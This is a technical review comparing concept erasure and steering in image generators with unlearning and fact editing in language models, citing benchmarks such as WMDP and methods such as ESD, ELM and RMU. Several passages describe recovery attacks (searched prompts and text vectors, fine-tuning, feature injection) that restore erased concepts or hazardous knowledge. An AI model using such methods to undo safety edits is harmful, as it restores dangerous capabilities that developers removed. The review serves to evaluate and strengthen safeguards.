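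### Sparse features in Flux and text encoders

Sparse features look less impressive in a larger generator without a matched picture to copy from. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Flux. At first, more than 99% of the features never became active, because a few dimensions dominated the activations. Rescaling the activations reduced the inactive share to under 30%. On average, the features were easier to interpret than MLP neurons, though a few neurons scored very highly.

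Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that adding a feature at a late layer has little effect when the feature is unrelated to what earlier layers have produced. Subtracting a feature removed only small details, and only with elaborate prompts. These observations come from examples, without a success rate.

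*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) placed the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Steering lowered the pictures' CLIP similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. The steered pictures' similarity to a longer prompt, which added the feature's attribute, was 0.228. The researchers take the rise from 0.216 to 0.228 as evidence that the attribute appeared. We can't tell how much of that rise comes from the extra word without knowing the unsteered pictures' similarity to the longer prompt. The drop from steering is also four times as large as the rise. The researchers found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, much harder to steer.

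### What happens as the strength rises

A slider's multiplier changes the weights linearly, but not the picture. Ezra and colleagues found that equal steps can skip a whole range of ages, and that the useful range differs between concepts. Settings from −3 to 3, the usual range in evaluations, can miss it entirely. To calibrate a slider, they test settings up to 16, divide CLIP similarity by LPIPS distance at each one, and keep the largest setting whose ratio stays above a threshold. They then respace the steps so that the concept changes evenly. This raised the overall score of trained sliders from 2.26 to 3.11, a gain larger than the gap between those sliders and Ezra and colleagues' own method. Much of a slider's apparent quality evidently depends on calibration, which here takes 390 trial pictures per concept.

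In language models, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured a trait's expression, coherence and relevance at coefficients from 1 to 20. Expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high coefficients. A minority of traits, mainly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derived curves that predict how a concept's probability in the generated text changes with steering strength. The predictions were right more often than wrong. They fit joy better than lying, and fit early layers worst.

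| Control | As the concept appears | Effect on other content | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | Useful settings vary by concept, and progress is uneven | LPIPS rises with an earlier start | Degraded pictures can keep a high CLIP score |
| One feature in *CASL* | Target attribute changes more with strength | Other attributes change in proportion | Precision falls with strength if several features change together |
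| Sparse feature in Flux | Needs a related prompt | Subtraction affects only small details | Artefacts appear when steering covers all seven steps, so Shabalin and colleagues use the first five |
| Steering vector in a language model | Trait rises, peaks, then declines | Relevance falls from the start | Coherence approaches zero at high coefficients |

The horizontal axes of these curves measure different quantities. A slider's setting multiplies a weight change, while a steering coefficient multiplies a vector of arbitrary length. Even the same sparse feature can have different strengths under different samplers. In SDXL, which uses classifier-free guidance, Surkov and colleagues add the feature to the prompted prediction and subtract it from the unprompted one, because adding it to both weakens the effect. If the feature shifts the two noise predictions by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, the guided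 prediction shifts by $(2w-1)\delta$, where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 7.5$, the shift is $14\delta$.

The RIEBench curves avoid this problem because both axes measure results, so a reader can compare sparse features, neurons and simple steering at the same LPIPS distance. They still cover single replacements more than gradual controls. *FlowSlider* (2026) points out that PIE-Bench, the source of RIEBench's prompts, includes edits such as turning a dog into a cat, which have no natural halfway point. With Ezra and colleagues' scores, a reader can compare image sliders on one model after each slider's settings are calibrated. In language models, dividing the strength by the length of the state makes strengths at different layers roughly comparable.

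These curves can't be used to compare images and text directly. LPIPS measures every visible difference, including changes that the edit requires, whereas coherence measures whether the writing still makes sense. Automated evaluators also gave lower trait scores to text from heavily steered models, but CLIP can give a ruined image a high score for containing the concept. A text curve that peaks and an image curve that keeps rising could therefore come from models that break down at about the same point.

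## Concept erasure in image generators and unlearning in language models

Setting a slider or steering vector to zero restores the original behaviour, so neither can remove anything permanently. Concept erasure changes the generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Developers want this mostly for models whose weights they publish, because anyone with the weights can disable a separate filter. Retraining on filtered images takes a lot of computing time and doesn't remove all the unwanted content. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data, took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found that it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

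In language models, researchers call the same aim unlearning. They usually try to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons or what happens in a series of novels.

The least thorough erasure stops the model from producing a concept only when a prompt names it. A more thorough edit also works when the prompt describes the concept in other words or only implies it. The most thorough kind removes from the weights whatever the model needs to produce the concept, so that neither an unusual input nor a little further training brings it back.

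### Training a model against its own guidance

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It aims to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\theta^*}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta^*$ is the edited one and $\eta$ sets the strength. Applying Bayes' rule and taking the gradient of the log probability, as with concept sliders, gives a target for the noise prediction:

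$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

The bracket is the difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates, and ESD subtracts it. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays as it was, generating a picture with guidance scale $w$ then gives

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) - w\eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

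With $\eta = 1$, the concept's name now pushes the picture away from the concept as hard as it used to push towards it.

Training takes 1,000 steps. At each step, the edited model partly denoises a picture from the prompt $c$, and a frozen copy of the original model predicts the remaining noise with and without the prompt. Training then moves the edited model's prediction towards the target. The formula has no term for other concepts, so ESD preserves them only to the extent that briefly training some of the weights does not affect them.

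The effect of erasure depends on which weights are changed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and hardly affected other painters' styles. ESD-u changes only the remaining layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. It also removed some of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On the 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

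To test ESD-x on artists' styles, the researchers asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and the original model's imitations 3.21. After erasure, pictures made with the artist's name averaged 1.12.

Objects were harder to erase cleanly. The researchers made ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased, and checked the images with a classifier. On average, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns removed them almost completely but lowered accuracy on the other classes by 26 points. Churches remained recognisable in 54.2% of images, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. Raising $\eta$ made erasure more complete but did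 more damage. At $\eta = 1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while at $\eta = 10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that the removal was permanent and that users couldn't circumvent it even with access to the weights, but later audits have contradicted this. The training target also gives some reason for doubt, because it reverses the model's response to a prompt without requiring the model to lose the features it used to draw the concept.

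### Substitutes, closed-form edits and feature removal

Instead of pushing away from a concept, an editor can map it to a substitute. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give a general form of this objective:

$$\min_{\theta^*}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_p) \rVert^2\Big]$$

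The first term makes the edited model respond to the erased concept $c_e$ as the original responded to the substitute $c_a$. The second term keeps its response to each protected concept $c_p$ unchanged. ESD with $\eta = 0$ would be a special case with the empty prompt as the substitute and no protected concepts.

The substitute chosen for an erased concept affects which other concepts change. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that mapping "nudity" to a neutral phrase lowers the quality of pictures of a "woman" or a "person". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that no single neutral substitute can be best for every concept.

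UCE and other closed-form edits make the same kind of substitution and preserve the concepts that the editor lists. *SPEED* (2025) points out that small errors on these protected concepts accumulate as more concepts are erased. To prevent this, it uses a null-space constraint, which requires the change $\Delta$ to a matrix to satisfy $\Delta c = 0$ for every text vector $c$ in the protected set. The matrix's output for those vectors then stays exactly the same, but each linearly independent vector in the set removes one direction that the edit could use, and outputs for concepts outside the set may still change.

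*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces RECE, which starts with a UCE edit, computes which text vectors still lead the edited model to generate the concept, and erases those too. It repeats this process for three rounds when the target is inappropriate content. *Receler* (2023) inserts a small trainable module after each cross-attention layer and trains it towards a target like ESD's. The original weights don't change, so they still encode whatever they did about the concept.

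Pruning sets selected weights or neurons to zero. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey, lists ConceptPrune, which prunes "skilled" neurons, among these methods. Pruning leaves the other weights untouched, but it preserves other concepts only if they don't depend on what it removed. Sparse autoencoders allow a finer selection. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe SAeUron, which weakens the sparse features associated with a concept only during generation and leaves the image model's weights unchanged. They also cite a finding that sparse features can detect a concept well and still cause visible artefacts when edited directly.

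*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies feature removal to language models and makes the change permanent. The method separates MLP neurons into finer features and removes the directions associated with a concept from the weights of all the neurons that contain them. This is meant to avoid the damage caused by deleting whole neurons that have several uses.

### Erasing more than a keyword

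Most of these methods identify a concept by one word or phrase. Pham and colleagues argue that a keyword is only one point in a much larger region. For example, people can ask for a picture of Barack Obama by name or as "the first Black U.S. president". The researchers also found that a model usually still drew a concept after they added noise to the prompt's text vector. An edit fitted to the keyword can miss the rest of the region. Like TIME's edits, it can also affect neighbouring concepts, such as "woman" when the keyword is "man".

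One proposed remedy for methods that train on the model's output is to erase the concept in many contexts. Training maps "Barack Obama" plus a context, such as waving, to "a man" plus the same context, instead of mapping the name alone to "a man". Because the context is the same on both sides, the training signal comes mainly from the difference in identity.

This fails for edits to the cross-attention matrices. The vectors for "Barack Obama waving" also carry information about waving, and erasing them damages the model's ability to draw anyone waving. For these edits, Pham and colleagues change only the vectors of the tokens that name the concept. Each such vector $\tau(c_e)^i$ becomes an average over a set of contexts $\mathbf{C}$:

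$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathbf{C}} \big(\alpha\,\tau(c_e)^i + (1-\alpha)\,\tau(c)^i\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the original name remains. The contexts themselves go on the protected list.

Pham and colleagues report that adding this to existing methods improved a GPT-based score for erasing celebrities by roughly 50% and better preserved unrelated concepts. The edited models also better resisted three kinds of recovery attack. These gains show that some earlier failures came from defining the concept too narrowly, but not that the edited models had lost the ability to draw it.

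### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

When an edited diffusion model is prompted for an erased concept and draws something else, that is weak evidence that the concept was removed. Even an unedited model draws something coherent when its prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent picture of something else could mean either that the edit removed the model's knowledge of the concept or that it steers the model away from it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes destruction-based removal, which makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the model is guided, from guidance-based avoidance, which redirects the guidance but leaves the model able to draw the concept.

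They tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. Four of the methods were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The fifth, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less likely. Task Vector first trains the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

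Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe:

- Input searches look for a prompt or text vector that still produces the concept.
- Context probes give the model part of a picture that contains the concept and let it complete the rest.
- A trajectory probe adds randomness during denoising, so that the model explores pictures it would normally miss.
- Concept tracing follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the edit becomes stronger.

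The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Named prompt | Searched prompt | Searched text vector | Completing a picture | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
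| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the concept, but their results differ in the other columns. UCE and both versions of ESD mostly avoid the concept rather than remove it, though ESD-u leaves less of it behind than the other two. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. Task Vector, STEREO and RECE don't fit neatly into either group. For example, RECE resisted prompts found by search but not text vectors found the same way, and STEREO did worse when given a picture to complete.

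Task Vector did well in these columns but could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing. Scores on this test are hard to interpret because the visible part of the picture already contains much of the concept. Inside the missing area, ESD-u's pictures resembled the concept slightly less than gradient ascent's did, the reverse of their order in the table.

Concept tracing gave a similar grouping. As the edits grew stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one nearby replacement for the concept, while ESD produced widely varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on avoidance can also produce a single replacement.

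The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to the model's other abilities. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of UCE's pictures but in only about half of those from STEREO and gradient ascent. This complicates the evidence for removal, since a model that draws everything worse will fail to draw the erased concept too. Task Vector preserved somewhat more of the model's other abilities and still resisted most probes, so general damage probably doesn't fully explain the resistance to recovery.

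The figures for added randomness need correcting in the other direction, because Lu and colleagues ran this probe several times and kept the picture most similar to the concept. Shi and colleagues tested the probe on their own set of erased models with only one picture per prompt, and it succeeded 4% of the time on average.

### Audits inside the network and without text

Shi and colleagues changed the model's activations directly rather than the prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original model, compared its features with those of the edited model, and selected about 30 that responded less to the concept after editing. They then added a fixed combination of these features to the edited model's activations and tested whether the concept came back in scenes they had not used to build the combination. As a control, they added the same amounts of randomly chosen features.

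The experiment covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough successfully suppressed images to test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the selected features restored it in at least 20 percentage points more of the images than the random ones did and a statistical test also supported the difference. This happened in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

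The total of 40 is on the high side, because the researchers tried two rules for choosing where to intervene and reported the better result for each combination. On their own, the rules recovered 22 and 37. A new test of one combination, cats erased with UCE, found a smaller effect. The selected features restored a cat in 7 of 48 images and random features in none, a difference below the 20-point threshold. When people judged a sample, they found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the selected features and 1 of 20 with random features. In other pictures, the detector sometimes responded to cat fur when there was no cat.

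A more basic uncertainty is where the recovered concept comes from. The added features carry information from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the edited model still responds to the concept's features, but leave open how much of the concept it has retained. Poor recovery of styles doesn't prove they were removed either, since a different kind of direction recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner more often.

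Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tested models with a probe that uses no text at all. They propose a defence that trains on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and one that image-editing software has altered to remove it. For Van Gogh's style, the second picture is a realistic version of the same scene. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ and $z^{\text{ref}}$ be the compressed versions of these pictures. Adding noise $\epsilon$ to the first gives $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$. Setting the model's estimate of the finished picture, $(z_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$, equal to $z^{\text{ref}}$ gives the training target for its noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$:

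$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Training moves the model's prediction towards this target with both the prompt and an empty prompt, so the model learns to turn a half-formed Van Gogh into an ordinary scene whatever the text. A third term is meant to preserve everything except the concept by keeping the model's predictions on the altered pictures close to those of the original model.

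The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier assigned to Van Gogh's style. The middle column gives the highest percentage from six attacks that use prompts or text vectors. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains the model against adversarial prompts.

| Model | Named prompt | Strongest text attack | Probe without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 72 |
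| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against text attacks helps a model resist them, but every earlier method left most of the ability to produce the style intact. VisualErase removed it on all three tests with little loss of general quality. Its highest failure rate was 8% for a celebrity and 0.1% for nudity. The same researchers also developed the probe that works without text, so independent attacks would be a stronger test of the defence, especially since earlier erasure methods also looked permanent until other groups examined them.

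### ELM and RMU

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted ESD's idea to text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory or ELM, uses two descriptions of a writer as prompts. The prompt $c_-$ presents the text as the work of an expert in the target subject, and $c_+$ presents it as the work of a novice. ELM aims for

$$P_{\theta^*}(X) \propto P_\theta(X)\left(\frac{P_\theta(X \mid c_+)}{P_\theta(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

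This is the ratio that concept sliders use, applied to a text $X$ instead of an image. In practice, ELM applies it one token at a time. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and an everyday word 0.4. With the expert prompt the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice prompt 0.4 and 0.6. For $\eta = 1$, ELM multiplies the term's probability by 0.5 and the everyday word's by 3. Rescaling to add up to 1 gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the edited model writes more like a novice than the original model does with the novice prompt.

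Training adjusts low-rank additions to the early layers so that the model produces these probabilities on texts about the subject. A second loss term keeps its probabilities on unrelated texts the same as the original model's. For smaller models, a third term trains the model on fluent continuations sampled from the target probabilities, because smaller models otherwise write gibberish when asked about the erased subject.

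Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's internal states. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Training pushes the model's activations in a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on texts about the target subject, and keeps them close to their original values on ordinary texts. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, even where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. Researchers still use RMU as a standard comparison, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

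Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU on these four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge. Fluency is the perplexity that a separate language model assigns to the edited model's text about the erased subject, and lower is better.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
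| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

ELM's advantage in erasure is large on Llama and negligible on Zephyr. The researchers' claim that ELM also writes more fluently is true only on Zephyr. Perplexity is a loose measure of fluency, because it can be low for dull or repetitive text. The researchers acknowledge that ELM's answers sometimes make little sense and that the edited model loses some accuracy on related safe subjects.

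Without ELM's loss term for unrelated texts, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, roughly the level of guessing. ESD has no such term, yet image generators edited with it still drew other objects fairly well. This could mean that knowledge is more interconnected in language models than in image generators, but the evidence is weak because ESD and ELM also differ in their training data, the number of weights they change and how they are scored.

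ELM was less successful at erasing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. On Llama-2-7B Chat, accuracy on questions about them fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above guessing. RMU reduced it to 51.0%, although Gandikota and colleagues say more tuning might have improved RMU's result.

They also looked for traces of the knowledge inside Zephyr. After either ELM or RMU, a simple classifier that reads the activations at each layer identified the correct answers little more often than guessing would. Automatically optimised prompts made the original model explain how to create a bioweapon, but failed with the ELM model. The evidence on prompts consists mainly of examples, and the researchers warn that a model could retain harmful knowledge that their tests don't detect.

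### Whether unlearned knowledge remains

Further training is a harder test than a prompt, but it may teach the model something new rather than revive old knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their audit to distinguish the two. They divided the supposedly removed facts into two groups that give no clues to each other, then let an attacker train the model on one group and tested it on the other. If the facts were no longer in the weights, learning the first group shouldn't help with the second.

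With current unlearning methods, the model regained 88% of its original accuracy on information from its main training, so the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also warn against the common shortcut of testing unlearning on invented facts that researchers have just taught the model, because this can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

Other audits measure how much target knowledge remains in a model before anyone attacks it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), the target knowledge was more accessible inside most unlearned language models, including some that passed the usual tests, than inside a model trained only on the other data. Models in which it was more accessible recovered more of it under further training. But when a model was trained directly to lower this audit score, the score fell and later recovery increased, because the training had hidden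 the knowledge from the audit. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also found that knowledge left in a model's representations predicts how often attacks succeed.

These results help explain how the classifier in the ELM experiments could find almost nothing. A simple probe detects knowledge only in the form it is built to detect. *K-Bench* (2026) draws a distinction for language models similar to that between avoidance and removal. It notes that methods that intervene only while the model runs may suppress an output but leave the underlying representation intact. Deeb and Roger's result shows that changing the weights doesn't avoid this problem.

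*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that earlier unlearning methods left knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors with which a language model first represents each token. EMBER, the paper's addition to existing methods, also removes features related to the concept from these vectors. After further training, a Llama model treated with EMBER regained at most 35% accuracy, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods, though the removal was still incomplete.

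### Images and text at three levels of erasure

On direct tests of the target, the best image edits seem to remove somewhat more of it than the language model edits do. UCE reduced the classifier's recognition of the erased objects by 97%, and ESD-u reduced it by 84%. Models can get some text questions right by guessing, so the text results count only accuracy above chance. ELM removed 88% of that accuracy on the biology questions for Zephyr, and 68% for Harry Potter.

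But the image tests are also easier. The prompt for the objects was "an image of a" followed by the exact name that the edit had targeted. ELM was trained on documents and tested on unseen multiple-choice questions, so a text result that looks like suppression on the named prompt already includes some generalisation to other wordings.

The evidence doesn't show whether erasure withstands rewording better in image generators or in language models. ESD-u removed 83% of nudity on prompts that often didn't mention it, which is a good result for ordinarily worded prompts. In Lu and colleagues' test of UCE and ESD, prompts found by search brought erased objects and styles back in 17% to 27% of images. Suslik and colleagues say that adversarial prompts often recover knowledge from unlearned language models too. Nobody in these studies ran equivalent searches on both kinds of model, and it isn't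 clear what would make them equivalent, since success means producing an appearance in one case and a correct statement in the other.

The reputation of image edits has the least support on whether they remove concepts from the weights. Searching for a text vector that would restore concepts erased by UCE brought them back in 71.2% of images, close to the unedited model's rate of about 78%. The figure is similar to Deeb and Roger's 88%, but the tests differ in two ways. The image search left the weights unchanged, which makes recovery harder. It also aimed for the erased concept itself, which makes recovery easier, whereas Deeb and Roger withheld the facts they tested. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which light fine-tuning restored erased behaviour in image models.

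The edits that best preserve other pictures also tend to leave the most of the erased concept in the model. UCE, which changes only cross-attention matrices, had the best score on unrelated concepts and the worst on searched text vectors. Gradient ascent had nearly the opposite results. VisualErase, which trains all the network's attention layers on pictures, with and without text, may be an exception. Its results resemble those for memorised pictures, where retraining the whole model against the attack worked but switching off a few neurons didn't. For erasure, the small, local changes that made image edits look precise seem to have blocked only the usual way of reaching the concept.

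## Whether architecture explains the difference

An erasure that only blocks the usual route to a concept can still leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Image edits might therefore be cleaner than text edits in the narrower sense of having fewer side effects, possibly because the architecture of image generators keeps a change from spreading.

The effect of architecture is clearest in convolution. A layer with a 3 × 3 kernel passes a change at one position only to that position and its immediate neighbours, so five such layers at the same resolution can spread it over at most an 11 × 11 square. The layer also applies the same kernel everywhere, so an editor can change every dome a generator draws by changing one set of weights. A U-Net adds a bottleneck, where an editor can alter the main content while the skip connections carry finer detail around the edit. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt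 enters through cross-attention matrices that act only on text, so an editor can change the effect of a word without altering the layers that produce the image.

In a language model, each token has one running state that combines information about the subject, the grammar and the topic, and every layer reads that state and adds to it. A single attention layer can carry a change at one token to every later token.

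This argument fits GANs better than Stable Diffusion, whose U-Net also has self-attention layers linking distant parts of the picture. A bottleneck alone also doesn't keep attributes separate. In Haas and colleagues' tests, the original h-space direction for glasses changed apparent age more than it changed glasses. The argument can still be tested. If it is right, an image generator built like a language model should be hard to edit without damage. And if diffusion generators are easy to edit partly because they revise the whole output repeatedly, a text generator that does the same should be easier to edit than one that writes from left to right.

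Several comparisons bear on these predictions, but each changes a different part of the design.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 with LLaDA, Qwen2.5 with Dream | Text, transformer layers, approximate size | Training objective, direction of attention, order of generation |
| Pythia with Mamba | Text, left-to-right generation, approximate size | Attention and MLP layers |
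| Stable Diffusion with Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro | Images, the aim of erasing a concept | Almost everything else |
| Stable Diffusion with FLUX | Images, gradual denoising | Convolution, the bottleneck, the route for text |

The models in the first row are all transformers, so they can test the generation process but not convolution.

### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns by filling in gaps. Training picks a probability $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token of a text with a mask at that probability, and penalises errors on the hidden tokens:

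$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is the masked version and $\mathrm{M}$ is the mask. To generate text, the model starts with every output position masked, predicts them all, keeps the most confident predictions and repeats. Every token can attend to tokens on both sides.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models of matching size and depth. LLaDA was trained from scratch and is compared with LLaMA-3-8B. Dream is compared with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights it started from, so that pair is more tightly controlled. But any similarity between Dream and Qwen2.5 could also come from the shared starting weights.

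The researchers first ran causal tracing. In all four models, the MLPs in the early to middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, as Meng and colleagues had found in GPT. The effect was weaker in the masked models. On the third of facts that each model predicted most confidently, restoring clean states recovered at most 85.9% of the lost probability in LLaMA-3 and 31.0% in LLaDA, and at most 77.0% in Qwen2.5 and 52.6% in Dream. The gap remained when they compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. They conclude that recall is more spread out in the masked models.

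They then edited 500 CounterFact facts in one batch with MEMIT. Their main change to the method was to put a mask in place of each token of the new answer. Since attention runs in both directions, these masks affect the state at the subject's name, so the researchers also computed the key with the masks present. The best place to edit was again the last token of the subject's name. The edited model had to write out the new answer in full, a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. LLaDA did so for 454 of the 500 facts and LLaMA-3 for 494, while Dream did so for 486 and Qwen2.5 for all 500. The researchers had also used these facts to choose the layers, so the scores may be slightly high.

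When prompts were reworded, LLaDA gave the new answer 56% of the time and Dream 51%. Specificity didn't fall in either model, but this is weak evidence that the edits left other facts intact. Even before editing, LLaDA answered only 18% of prompts about neighbouring subjects correctly and Dream 17%, so there was little room for a decline.

### Why longer answers fail

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that about 98% of CounterFact's new answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary. To test longer answers, it adapts KAMEL, a dataset of facts from Wikidata, and edits 200 facts at each answer length. The table gives the percentage of these edits that took effect. "Repaired" refers to a modified version of the editing method.

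| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, repaired | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The failures come from a mismatch between how MEMIT computes the edit and how a masked model writes the answer. Let the new answer be $o_1, \dots, o_N$ and the prompt $p$. In an autoregressive model, MEMIT searches for a value that maximises

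$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(o_j \mid p, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

Each token's probability depends on the correct tokens before it, exactly as it will when the model writes the answer. In a masked model, the direct adaptation maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(o_j \mid p, \mathrm{M}, \dots, \mathrm{M})$$

with every position of the answer still hidden. But once the model has filled in its first token, it is in a state that the edit never covered.

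The researchers tested this on LLaDA, using edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer. When they revealed one correct token, the model got at least one remaining token wrong in 33% of two-token cases and 53% of four-token cases. The model's own output showed the same instability. When the answer should have been "trance", made of the tokens "tr" and "ance", it sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

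The repair reveals a random selection of the correct tokens at each step of the search for the new value, and requires the model to predict the rest. For four-token answers, this raised LLaDA's success rate from 27% to 73%. The repaired version also used four times as many optimisation steps, but extra steps alone raised the rate only to 39%, so most of the gain came from the partly filled answers. Revealing tokens at random worked better than revealing them from left to right. Without the repair, making LLaDA write from left to right didn't help, with a success rate of 25% on four-token answers.

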